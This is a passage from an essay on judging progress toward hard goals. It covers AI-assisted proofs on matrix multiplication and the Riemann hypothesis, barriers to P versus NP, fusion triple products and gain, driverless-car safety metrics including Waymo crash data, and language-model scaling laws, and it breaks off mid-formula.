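Suppose the task is to multiply one polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁ to P₍c₊₁₎. Multiply A instead by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on. Then shift each result by one more power of z than the last and add them all up. Almost everything cancels:

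$$\sum_{j=1}^{c} z^{j-1} A\,(P_j - zP_{j+1}) = AP_1 - z^c A P_{c+1}$$

If c is large enough, AP₁ occupies only the low powers of z and the other term only the high ones. AP₁ can then be read off directly, and the other products follow one after another, so c multiplications produce c + 1 products. This saves nothing yet, because the differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials. But the method also puts part of one more product in the gap of unused powers between the two surviving terms. The c multiplications then give c + 2 results, which saves more work than the longer differences add.

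Pass repeats the trick in many variables at once and converts the result into an identity like Strassen's. For each choice of c, the exponent can come as close as desired to

$$\frac{3}{2} \cdot \frac{\log\left(1 + \frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1 + \frac{2}{c}\right)}$$

The expression is about 2.367 when c = 10, which is already lower than every result of the laser method, and about 2.261 when c = 100. For very large c, the two logarithms approach 3/c and 2/c, so the expression approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

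The old barriers did not apply to OpenAI's method, because they concerned methods that start from the Coppersmith–Winograd identity. OpenAI's argument still relied on Strassen's 1988 framework for comparing such identities. Other researchers quickly confirmed the bound, including Amir Shpilka, who worked out an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026).

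Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam also proved a new barrier, showing that this kind of argument cannot do better than 9/4. Researchers had known of a similar limit on an earlier method since 2015, and the exponent turned out to lie beyond it. The new limit is the exponent itself, but researchers could not have known that from the barrier alone.

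Determining whether a faster algorithm was possible required a lower bound that holds for all algorithms, and the known bounds were weak. Markus Bläser, for example, had proved that about 2.5n² multiplications are necessary, but a constant such as 2.5 has no effect on the exponent. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. The proof is by contradiction. Maier explains that a faster algorithm would make it possible to repeatedly compress a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. Aaronson found the lower bound more shocking than the value of ω, because he had never expected any bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

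OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, a proof assistant. Proofs in Lean are code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the 257,771 lines of code. Two separately written kernels accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no gaps.

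The result has no practical use so far. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that its hidden constants are so large that it would save time only on matrices far larger than any used in practice. The earlier record-setting algorithms were galactic too. The exponent was therefore a poor measure of how fast computers multiply matrices, though it was a good measure of progress on the theoretical question.

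OpenAI settled another old question on the same evening. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal of N samples into its frequencies, takes about N log N steps, and nobody had improved on that since the 1960s. In October OpenAI lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to roughly 0.9999999999999. Seven weeks later, Aaronson reports, it proved that the right power is 1/2. The October improvement was a tiny fraction of the final one, so anyone judging by its size would have expected the full result to take much longer.

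### The Riemann hypothesis

The score used to measure progress on matrix multiplication had to reach the answer eventually, but neither of the two well-known scores for the Riemann hypothesis could have settled it.

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function's zeros are the values of s at which it equals 0. The hypothesis is that, apart from one easily described family, all the zeros lie on the critical line, the line in the complex plane where the real part of s is 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that if the hypothesis is true, the count of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

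One measure of progress on the Riemann hypothesis was the number of zeros of the zeta function that computers had checked. By 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed that the first twelve trillion or so lie on the critical line. But there are infinitely many zeros, and some patterns in number theory hold for a very long time and then fail. For example, a standard formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are below a given number. The estimate is too high in every case anyone has computed, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it must sometimes be too low. The first number for which it is too low probably has more than 300 digits.

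The other score was the share of zeros that mathematicians could prove to be on the line. 冷眸 (2026) gives its history in *Claude挑战黎曼猜想失败，却刷新了沉寂数十年的数学下界*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros are on the line, and Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that they make up a positive share of all zeros. Norman Levinson raised the share to one third in 1974, Brian Conrey raised it above two fifths in 1989, and by 2020 it had reached 5/12, or just under 42%.

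In August 2026 the bound jumped to 67.2%, after an Anthropic employee told an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed to prove the hypothesis but proved the better bound in the attempt. The Huxiu article cautions that this does not mean the hypothesis is 67.2% proved, and adds that the new method cannot raise the bound above about 68.2%.

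Even a share of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis. Among the numbers up to a million, 99.9% are not perfect squares, and the share approaches 100% as the range grows, although there are infinitely many squares. In the same way, 100% of the zeros could lie on the line while infinitely many others lay off it, and a single exception would make the hypothesis false.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) stated that the company did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof. They do not seem to have done so, but the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof of the hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November, a little over three months later.

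The proof does not appear to build on either score. Its central idea comes from work by Sergei Stepanov around 1969 on a related statement, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. That version had already been proved in the 1940s. Stepanov's argument depends on counting certain zeros several times, and mathematicians did not know how to do this with whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute for this step. By Alpöge's account, the first pieces date from early October, so it took about six weeks to get from a promising idea to a finished proof.

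The jump in August was better evidence about Claude than about the Riemann hypothesis. It showed that an AI system could improve on decades of expert work in this field, which turned out to be very important. Few people seem to have interpreted it that way. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as noting that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

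### Seventeen million lines that nobody had read

Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean but no paper. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that a written version existed but ran to more than 250,000 pages. In the past, experts might have spent years deciding whether to believe such a proof, but this time it took a day.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they checked (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics):

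1. The formal statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles, which dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid, according to several checkers in different programming languages. Two of these come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

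Only the first check depends on human judgement, and it concerns a short definition that experts had vetted long before. A sceptic therefore has to read only a few lines instead of 17 million. No measure of AGI has anything comparable, because the definition of AGI is still in dispute.

Mathematicians can be certain that a theorem is true without knowing why. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, observes that the checks do not explain the proof. Terence Tao places the proof at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. If the goal was to understand the primes better, much of the work remains to be done.

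### P versus NP

Researchers have not proved whether P equals NP, so nobody can yet score guesses about how near a proof is. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One problem in NP is seating wedding guests at ten tables so that no two enemies share one. Checking a finished seating plan is quick, but finding one may take vastly longer, and no known method is fast for every guest list. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ.

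The field has accumulated barriers instead of progress. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found the first, **relativization**, in 1975. They imagined giving every computer an "oracle", a box that instantly answers questions of one particular kind. Most proofs in the field at the time would still work with any oracle. But the three described one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. A proof that works with every oracle would have to reach the same conclusion in both cases, so no such proof can settle whether P equals NP.

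Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified the **natural proofs** barrier in the 1990s. An obvious way to prove P ≠ NP is to show that some NP problem has no small circuits, where a circuit is a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Researchers usually look for a property that no function with small circuits has. In the proofs Razborov and Rudich knew, the property was easy to test for, and almost every random function had it. Such a property could be used to tell random functions from functions that small circuits compute, which modern cryptography depends on being infeasible. If the cryptography is sound, proofs of this kind cannot establish that P ≠ NP.

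By then, researchers had found a way past relativization by turning logical formulas into polynomials. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this was not enough to settle P versus NP either, a barrier called **algebrization**. They gave computers a stronger oracle that also answers questions about a polynomial version of itself. The polynomial techniques still work with these oracles, but P and NP are equal with some of them and different with others.

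None of the three barriers suggests that P ≠ NP is unprovable. They are useful mainly for ruling out attempts that can't work. If someone announces a proof that would work just as well with any oracle, a reader can reject it without finding the mistake. A successful proof must get past all three barriers, but getting past them doesn't show how much work remains.

Mathematicians can also track the size of the circuits that a problem provably needs. Proving that this size grows faster than every fixed power of N, for some NP problem with N bits of input, would prove P ≠ NP. For decades the best lower bound for any explicitly described problem was a little over 3N. The work on matrix multiplication has now improved on this. *Go Check Yourself* confirmed in Lean that testing whether a list has repeated entries takes at least a constant times N(log N)^η gates, where η is a positive number that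 nobody has yet calculated. If η were 0.1, the factor (log N)^η would be about 1.4 for a billion bits.

The bound is a long-sought breakthrough, but it is tiny compared with what a proof of P ≠ NP requires. Improving it could never produce that proof, because the bound concerns a problem that sorting the list solves quickly. Only the technique could carry over to harder problems, and the size of the bound does not indicate whether it will.

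Two experts drew opposite conclusions that autumn about whether a proof of P ≠ NP was near. That same week, OpenAI and Anthropic had produced proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about how hard polynomials are to compute. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that "for the first time ever" he felt in his bones that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, also believes P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), he stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

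Aaronson judges by how quickly neighbouring problems have been solved, and Fortnow by the lack of a plan for this one. The lack of a plan has been a poor guide lately. In August 2026 the online list's entry on matrix multiplication still had "none known" under the heading "Endgame", and the question was solved by the end of November. Aaronson's evidence is also weak in one respect, because the problems solved first may have been the ones best suited to AI. On balance recent events favour Aaronson, but they give much weaker support to any particular date than to the claim that a solution will come sooner than it looks.

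### When the remaining work can be counted

Once mathematicians have a complete plan for a proof, they can sometimes say exactly how much is left to do. In projects that use Lean, a program that checks proofs, the plan is often a blueprint, which breaks the proof into lemmas (smaller results used to prove the main one) and includes a graph of which lemmas depend on which. A lemma turns blue when everything it relies on is ready, so that a volunteer can start on it, and green when Lean has accepted its proof. In late 2023, Tao and his collaborators used a blueprint to formalise their new proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a statement about sets with few distinct sums. They finished in about three weeks, and anyone could follow their progress on the graph.

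The count is meaningful because Lean can confirm that the main theorem follows from the full list of lemmas before they are all proved, by letting an author mark a lemma as assumed for now. OpenCog's designers had no such way to check that their components would together produce general intelligence.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, provides a way to count progress in turning the proof into mathematics that people can read. His draft guide, which had grown to 265 pages two days after the announcement, derives the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers and a few supporting estimates. It reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses that still need a written proof. Readers can track how many remain, though the last may be harder than all the others combined.

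Such counts also depend on the route taken to the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original 17 million. Anyone working through the first version line by line would no longer have needed to do most of the remaining work.

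## How engineers judge progress: fusion and driverless cars

Mathematicians know exactly what would count as finishing a proof, but the scores they follow can give them little idea of how much work remains. Engineers are sometimes better placed, because they can use physics to calculate how well a machine must perform to do its job. Nuclear fusion is the best example. The developers of driverless cars had no such theory, and the figure outsiders followed for years was a poor guide to how safe the cars were and when they would be ready.

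### The energy balance in a fusion plasma

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The easiest reaction to achieve combines deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into a helium nucleus (an alpha particle) and a neutron. Nuclei repel one another, so the fuel must be hot enough for them to collide hard. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of free nuclei and electrons. The neutron escapes with four-fifths of the energy. The alpha particle has the rest and, because it is electrically charged, can stay in the plasma and heat it.

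In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out when such a plasma would give back a useful amount of energy. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, extend his argument to a plasma that keeps itself hot, a condition known as ignition. The heat from alpha particles grows with the square of the density, because doubling the density doubles both the number of nuclei and the number of partners each one can hit. The plasma loses energy through X-rays, which its electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei, and through heat that leaks out at the edges. The X-ray loss also grows with the square of the density. The energy confinement time is how long the plasma would take to leak as much heat as it contains.

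At ignition, the alpha particles make up for both losses without any outside heating:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,n^2 \langle\sigma v\rangle\, \varepsilon_\alpha \;\geq\; C_B\, n^2 \sqrt{T} + \frac{3nT}{\tau_E}$$

Here $n$ is the density of nuclei, $T$ the temperature and $\tau_E$ the energy confinement time. The term $\langle\sigma v\rangle$ measures how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature, $\varepsilon_\alpha$ is the energy of one alpha particle, and $C_B$ is a constant that sets the strength of the X-ray loss.

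Physicists give plasma temperatures in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 12 million degrees Celsius. Below 4.3 keV the X-ray loss exceeds the alpha heating at every density, so no plasma can ignite, however well its container holds the heat. Above that temperature, rearranging the inequality gives

$$n\,T\,\tau_E \;\geq\; \frac{3T^2}{\tfrac{1}{4}\langle\sigma v\rangle\, \varepsilon_\alpha - C_B\sqrt{T}}$$

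The left-hand side, called the triple product, is density times temperature times confinement time. The right-hand side depends only on temperature. For deuterium and tritium, the right-hand side is lowest at 14 keV, or about 160 million degrees, where ignition requires a triple product of 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. A triple product of only 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV·s/m³ is enough for the fuel to release as much energy as it absorbs.

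A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times less dense than air, would need to hold its heat for about two seconds at a temperature of 14 keV to ignite. A fuel pellet compressed by lasers flies apart in less than a billionth of a second, so it has to be far denser.

### Forty years of rising records

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) updates the list of results. The table shows some of the experiments that confined plasma with magnetic fields. Its last column compares each experiment's triple product with the minimum for ignition.

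| Year | Experiment | Temperature (keV) | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Share of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA, Britain | 0.09 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 0.00003% |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 0.3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0007% |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.5 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 4% |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 43 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 27% |
| 2039 (planned) | ITER, France | 20 | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 255% |

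Between 1957 and 1995 the triple product rose almost 900,000-fold, doubling about every two years. At that pace a magnetic experiment would have reached the ignition threshold around 1999. None has, and no tokamak (a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber, the leading design) has beaten TFTR's triple product. Researchers could use theory to calculate correctly how much further the triple product had to rise, but not when it would reach the threshold. The next step needed a much larger machine, and the governments behind ITER have taken decades to build it.

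The triple product can also be misleading on its own. Engineers can trade density against confinement time, but neither can make up for a bad temperature. MagLIF, an American experiment that uses an electric current to crush a metal cylinder of fuel, passed a triple product of 10²¹ at a temperature of only 2.6 keV, which is too cold for ignition at any density. TFTR was much hotter than the ideal, and its fusion power was only 27% of the heating power. JET, a European tokamak, reached 64% in 1997 with a lower triple product. Wurzel and Hsu also warn that advocates of particular designs sometimes inflate their figures by using the pulse length in place of the energy confinement time.

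Physicists can catch such mistakes because they know which quantities matter and why. A sceptic who hears of a record triple product can ask for the temperature and confinement time separately and work out what they imply, but nobody can do the same with a record score on an AI benchmark.

### Ignition without a power station

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, whose walls give off X-rays that crush a pellet of fuel. In 1997 a National Academies review defined ignition as getting more energy out of the fusion reactions than the laser put in. In August 2021 NIF started a burn that spread through the fuel, which some physicists count as ignition, but the shot returned only about 70% of the laser energy. On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15. This ratio of about 1.5, known as the scientific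 gain, met the 1997 definition.

By then the triple product was no longer a useful measure for NIF. In NIF's best shots, the burning fuel blows itself apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time, so the triple product falls as the energy released rises. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop plotting it for NIF after the August 2021 shot and track the gain instead.

The gain has continued to rise. NIF released 5.2 megajoules in February 2024, and on 7 April 2025 it released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13. The latest annual report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility, still lists that shot as the record. An earlier test of the same target design reached a gain of 2.4, and the laboratory attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy.

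However, the laser drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver its 2.05 in 2022, so the fuel gave back about 1% of the electricity used. Scientific gain leaves out this loss because it counts only the energy that reaches the target. Wurzel and Hsu use a second measure, engineering gain, to compare the electricity a plant would send to the grid with the electricity it would use to run itself:

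$$Q_{\text{eng}} = \eta_{\text{elec}}\,\eta_{\text{heat}}\,(Q_{\text{sci}} + 1) - 1$$

Here $Q_{\text{sci}}$ is the scientific gain, $\eta_{\text{heat}}$ is the share of the input electricity that reaches the fuel chamber as heating, and $\eta_{\text{elec}}$ is the share of the resulting heat that the plant turns back into electricity, typically 40%. NIF's laser is less than 1% efficient, so a plant built around it would need a scientific gain of about 365 just to power itself. A modern laser with 10% efficiency would lower the required gain to 24. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical laser plant needs a gain of about 100, and a practical magnetic plant about 20.

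A power station would also have to repeat the shot continuously. The record 8.6 megajoules is about 2.4 kilowatt-hours, or what a household oven uses in an hour or two. A one-gigawatt station would need nearly 300 such shots every second, while NIF fires a few times a day at most. NIF is not working toward that rate, because its main purpose is research for the nuclear weapons stockpile. A newly approved increase in the laser's energy serves the same purpose, according to NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for those weapons. The facility's director, Brunton (2026), told users in *National Ignition Facility Update* that damage to the optics has meanwhile forced the operators to limit the laser's energy.

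Besides achieving energy gain, a fusion company's reactor must make its own tritium, survive years of neutron bombardment, be easy to repair, and produce electricity at a price people will pay. Wurzel and Hsu point out that most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower triple products than tokamaks or laser fusion, because they expect those designs to be cheaper and easier to build. Their investors are betting that the approach with the highest triple product will not be the first to succeed. The triple product is still an excellent measure of how close a design is to a burning plasma, but it was never meant to measure progress toward a power station.

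### Miles per disengagement

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements each year. A disengagement happened when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement. For example, a company that drove 40,000 miles with eight disengagements scored 5,000 miles per disengagement.

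Companies could improve this score without improving their cars. They could test on quiet suburban streets and do their harder testing in another state, on a private track or in simulation, where it didn't count. They could also tell their drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. Even when companies reported honestly, someone had to judge whether safety had required the driver to step in.

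Companies also did not have to count miles driven under a deployment permit, so those that succeeded commercially reported less of their driving. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which announced the last set of results, stated that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

At first, there were too few crashes to tell whether companies with more miles per disengagement had safer cars. *Autonomous Vehicles*, an early study of the California reports, covered twelve accidents, and the self-driving car was at fault in only one of them.

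Meanwhile, companies missed the dates they had forecast for driverless cars. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services by 2021. General Motors planned to launch a driverless taxi service through its subsidiary Cruise in 2019, and in April of that year Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. The companies did not publicly derive these dates from disengagement figures, so the failures are not a direct test of the metric. But the figures gave little indication that the dates were unrealistic.

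A simple model shows why early improvement can be misleading. In it, a car has 1,000 separate faults. Ten of them each cause a failure once in 10,000 miles, and the other 990 each cause one in 100 million miles. At first the car fails about once every 1,000 miles. After engineers fix the ten common faults, it fails about once every 100,000 miles, a hundredfold improvement. For the next hundredfold improvement, they would have to fix 980 of the remaining faults. A test fleet would have to drive 100 million miles, on average, to encounter any given one.

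California abolished disengagement reports in April 2026. Companies now report system failures, hard braking, cars that get stuck in traffic, and total miles, including miles driven under deployment permits.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Engineers could instead count deaths, but deaths are rare. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. They used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

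Suppose a fleet of driverless cars is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. The probability that it completes $m$ miles without a death is approximately

$$e^{-1.09\,m/100{,}000{,}000}$$

A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about a 34% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, so a clean record over that distance would prove little. The chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. If a fleet drives that far without a death, its makers can say with 95% confidence that it is no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and showing a modest improvement over human drivers takes far more miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before putting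 them on sale.

Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance RAND had called for ten years earlier. This is not conclusive, because RAND's figure assumes no deaths. The California State Assembly counted two that companies had reported to the federal road safety agency since 2021, although its count covers every company and includes deaths regardless of fault. The human rate has also changed. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would lower the requirement to about 224 million miles. Waymo also updated its software many times over those 271.3 million miles, so they do not all test the same version.

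Researchers can reach an answer sooner by counting more common events. Waymo noted in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that 6.1 million test miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions. But a car that avoids minor collisions could still be bad at avoiding deaths, so it is better to count crashes that injure people.

### Waymo's crash record

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Waymo's own researchers, does this. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives some of their other results, including 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Waymo has since applied the same method to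 all its driverless miles through June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human rates come from police records in the places where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This matching matters because the human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

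An earlier study of 7.1 million miles had already found 80% fewer injury crashes, and the estimate has hardly changed since, although the mileage has grown almost fortyfold. The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the about 58 that human drivers would have had.

Waymo has an interest in these numbers, so independent work is valuable. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit funded by auto insurers, read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. According to Carrier Management (2026), the study covered about 50 million Waymo miles and 64 crashes. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis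 show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that the injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, based on a small sample.

The human figures may look worse partly because they include old cars without modern safety features. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles addressed this by comparing Waymo with people driving the newest cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

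The human figures also include drunk and exhausted drivers, so the comparison does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. It does not cover snow or adjust for the time of day. It applies only to Waymo, because the insurance institute's researchers could not get mileage data for other companies. Within those limits, the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the drivers around them, and it is far better than the evidence from miles per disengagement.

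### Technology readiness levels

Engineers also need to judge technologies that nobody has used yet. In the 1970s NASA began developing a scale for this purpose, and it now has nine technology readiness levels:

| Level | What engineers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic scientific principle holds |
| 2 | The principle has a plausible application |
| 3 | An experiment confirms that the key function works |
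| 4 | A component works in the laboratory |
| 5 | The component works in realistic conditions |
| 6 | A prototype of the system works in realistic conditions |
| 7 | A prototype works in the real setting, such as space |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its qualification tests |
| 9 | The finished system has done its job on a real mission |

Each level is a milestone, and each differs from the last mainly in how closely the test resembles real use. A landing radar for Mars might reach level 4 on a workbench and level 5 on a helicopter over a desert, but it cannot reach level 9 until it has helped a spacecraft land. Better workbench results would not raise its level, which protects the scale against the kind of gaming that spoiled the disengagement reports.

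The levels are not equal steps, however. Moving from level 6 to level 7 may cost more than all the earlier steps combined, so a project at level 6 of nine is not necessarily two-thirds finished. A level also applies only to a particular setting. A radar proven on Mars would have to be requalified for Venus, and a driverless car proven in Phoenix would still have to be tested in snow.

California's new rules for driverless cars follow similar logic. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the maker of an ordinary-sized car must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to operate commercially. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Regulators must rely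 mainly on the safety case because 50,000 miles is far too few to measure how often serious crashes happen.

### Engineering compared with mathematics

Success in engineering is usually a matter of degree. A car that crashes every ten miles and one that crashes every ten million can both drive, and people have to decide what rate they will accept. Reliability is part of the goal, and a rare failure can decide whether a product survives. In August 2023 Cruise won approval to run its driverless taxis in San Francisco around the clock. That October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped, then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. California revoked the company's permit after claims that it had misrepresented the crash, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

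Parts that work separately can also fail when combined. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign in California. A diagnostic check meant to make the car safer had treated a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's location and shut down the self-driving system, which may have been working properly. The car crashed within two and a half seconds of the shutdown.

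Some failures appear only in everyday use. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road. Crash rates do not measure this kind of failure, in which many cars with the same software get stuck at once for the same reason.

Mathematics differs on nearly all of these points. A theorem is either proved or not, and a correct proof stays correct, whereas a car that is safe today may not be safe after a city redesigns its streets. A single zero off the critical line would have refuted the Riemann hypothesis, but a driverless car that crashes once in ten million miles may still have an excellent record. Mathematicians can confirm that a set of lemmas implies a theorem before they have proved the lemmas, while engineers usually have to put the parts together to find out whether they work. Both fields can sometimes rule out an approach in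 advance, mathematicians with barrier results and fusion physicists with the 4.3 keV minimum. But success in engineering tends to come with more warning. The bound on matrix multiplication hardly moved for 34 years and then fell to its final value within months, whereas Waymo's weekly rides rose publicly from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025.

AGI projects resemble engineering in that their systems can be more or less capable, must be reliable, combine many parts, and have to work outside the laboratory. By NASA's standards, most AI benchmarks are still laboratory tests, since few of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. AGI projects also resemble unsolved mathematics, because nobody knows how much work is left and a single new idea could remove most of it. But they lack the exact statement of the goal that mathematicians have, and they have no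 threshold like Lawson's. The closest thing AI has to Lawson's theory is its scaling laws, which predict how a model's error in training falls as developers add data and computing power. Nobody has worked out how low that error would have to be for a model to count as an AGI.

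## Training loss: the most predictable measure in AI

A language model learns by guessing the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it guesses. Scaling laws relate the loss to the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Researchers found these laws by training hundreds of models and fitting curves to the results, not by deriving them from physics, as with Lawson's criterion for fusion. Companies can still use them to forecast a model's loss before they pay to train it. The AI researcher Sam Bowman called such precise prediction "unusual in the history of software" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

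### What loss measures

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11 on that word, and a model that gave it 10% has a loss of 2.30. Researchers average the loss over a huge number of tokens.

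Predicting the next token well can require real knowledge, for example when the token is in the last line of a proof. But most tokens are easy to predict, and the loss is an average over all of them, so a large improvement in ability can lower it only slightly. If one token in a thousand takes difficult reasoning, and a new model raises the probability of the correct token in those cases from 1% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.0045.

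Loss also depends on the text. The loss of DeepMind's model Chinchilla was 0.34 bits per byte on a collection of computer code and between 0.65 and 0.72 on collections of books, so losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text.

### The Chinchilla formula

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls predictably as models grow. They advised developers with ten times more computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion after training more than 400 models at DeepMind. They found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, and they fitted this formula to the losses:

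$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

- $L$ is the average loss per token.
- $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on.
- $E = 1.69$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next.
- $A = 406.4$ and $a = 0.34$ determine how much loss the model's limited size adds.
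- $B = 410.7$ and $b = 0.28$ determine how much loss the limited amount of text adds.

DeepMind tested the advice by building Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those numbers the formula gives

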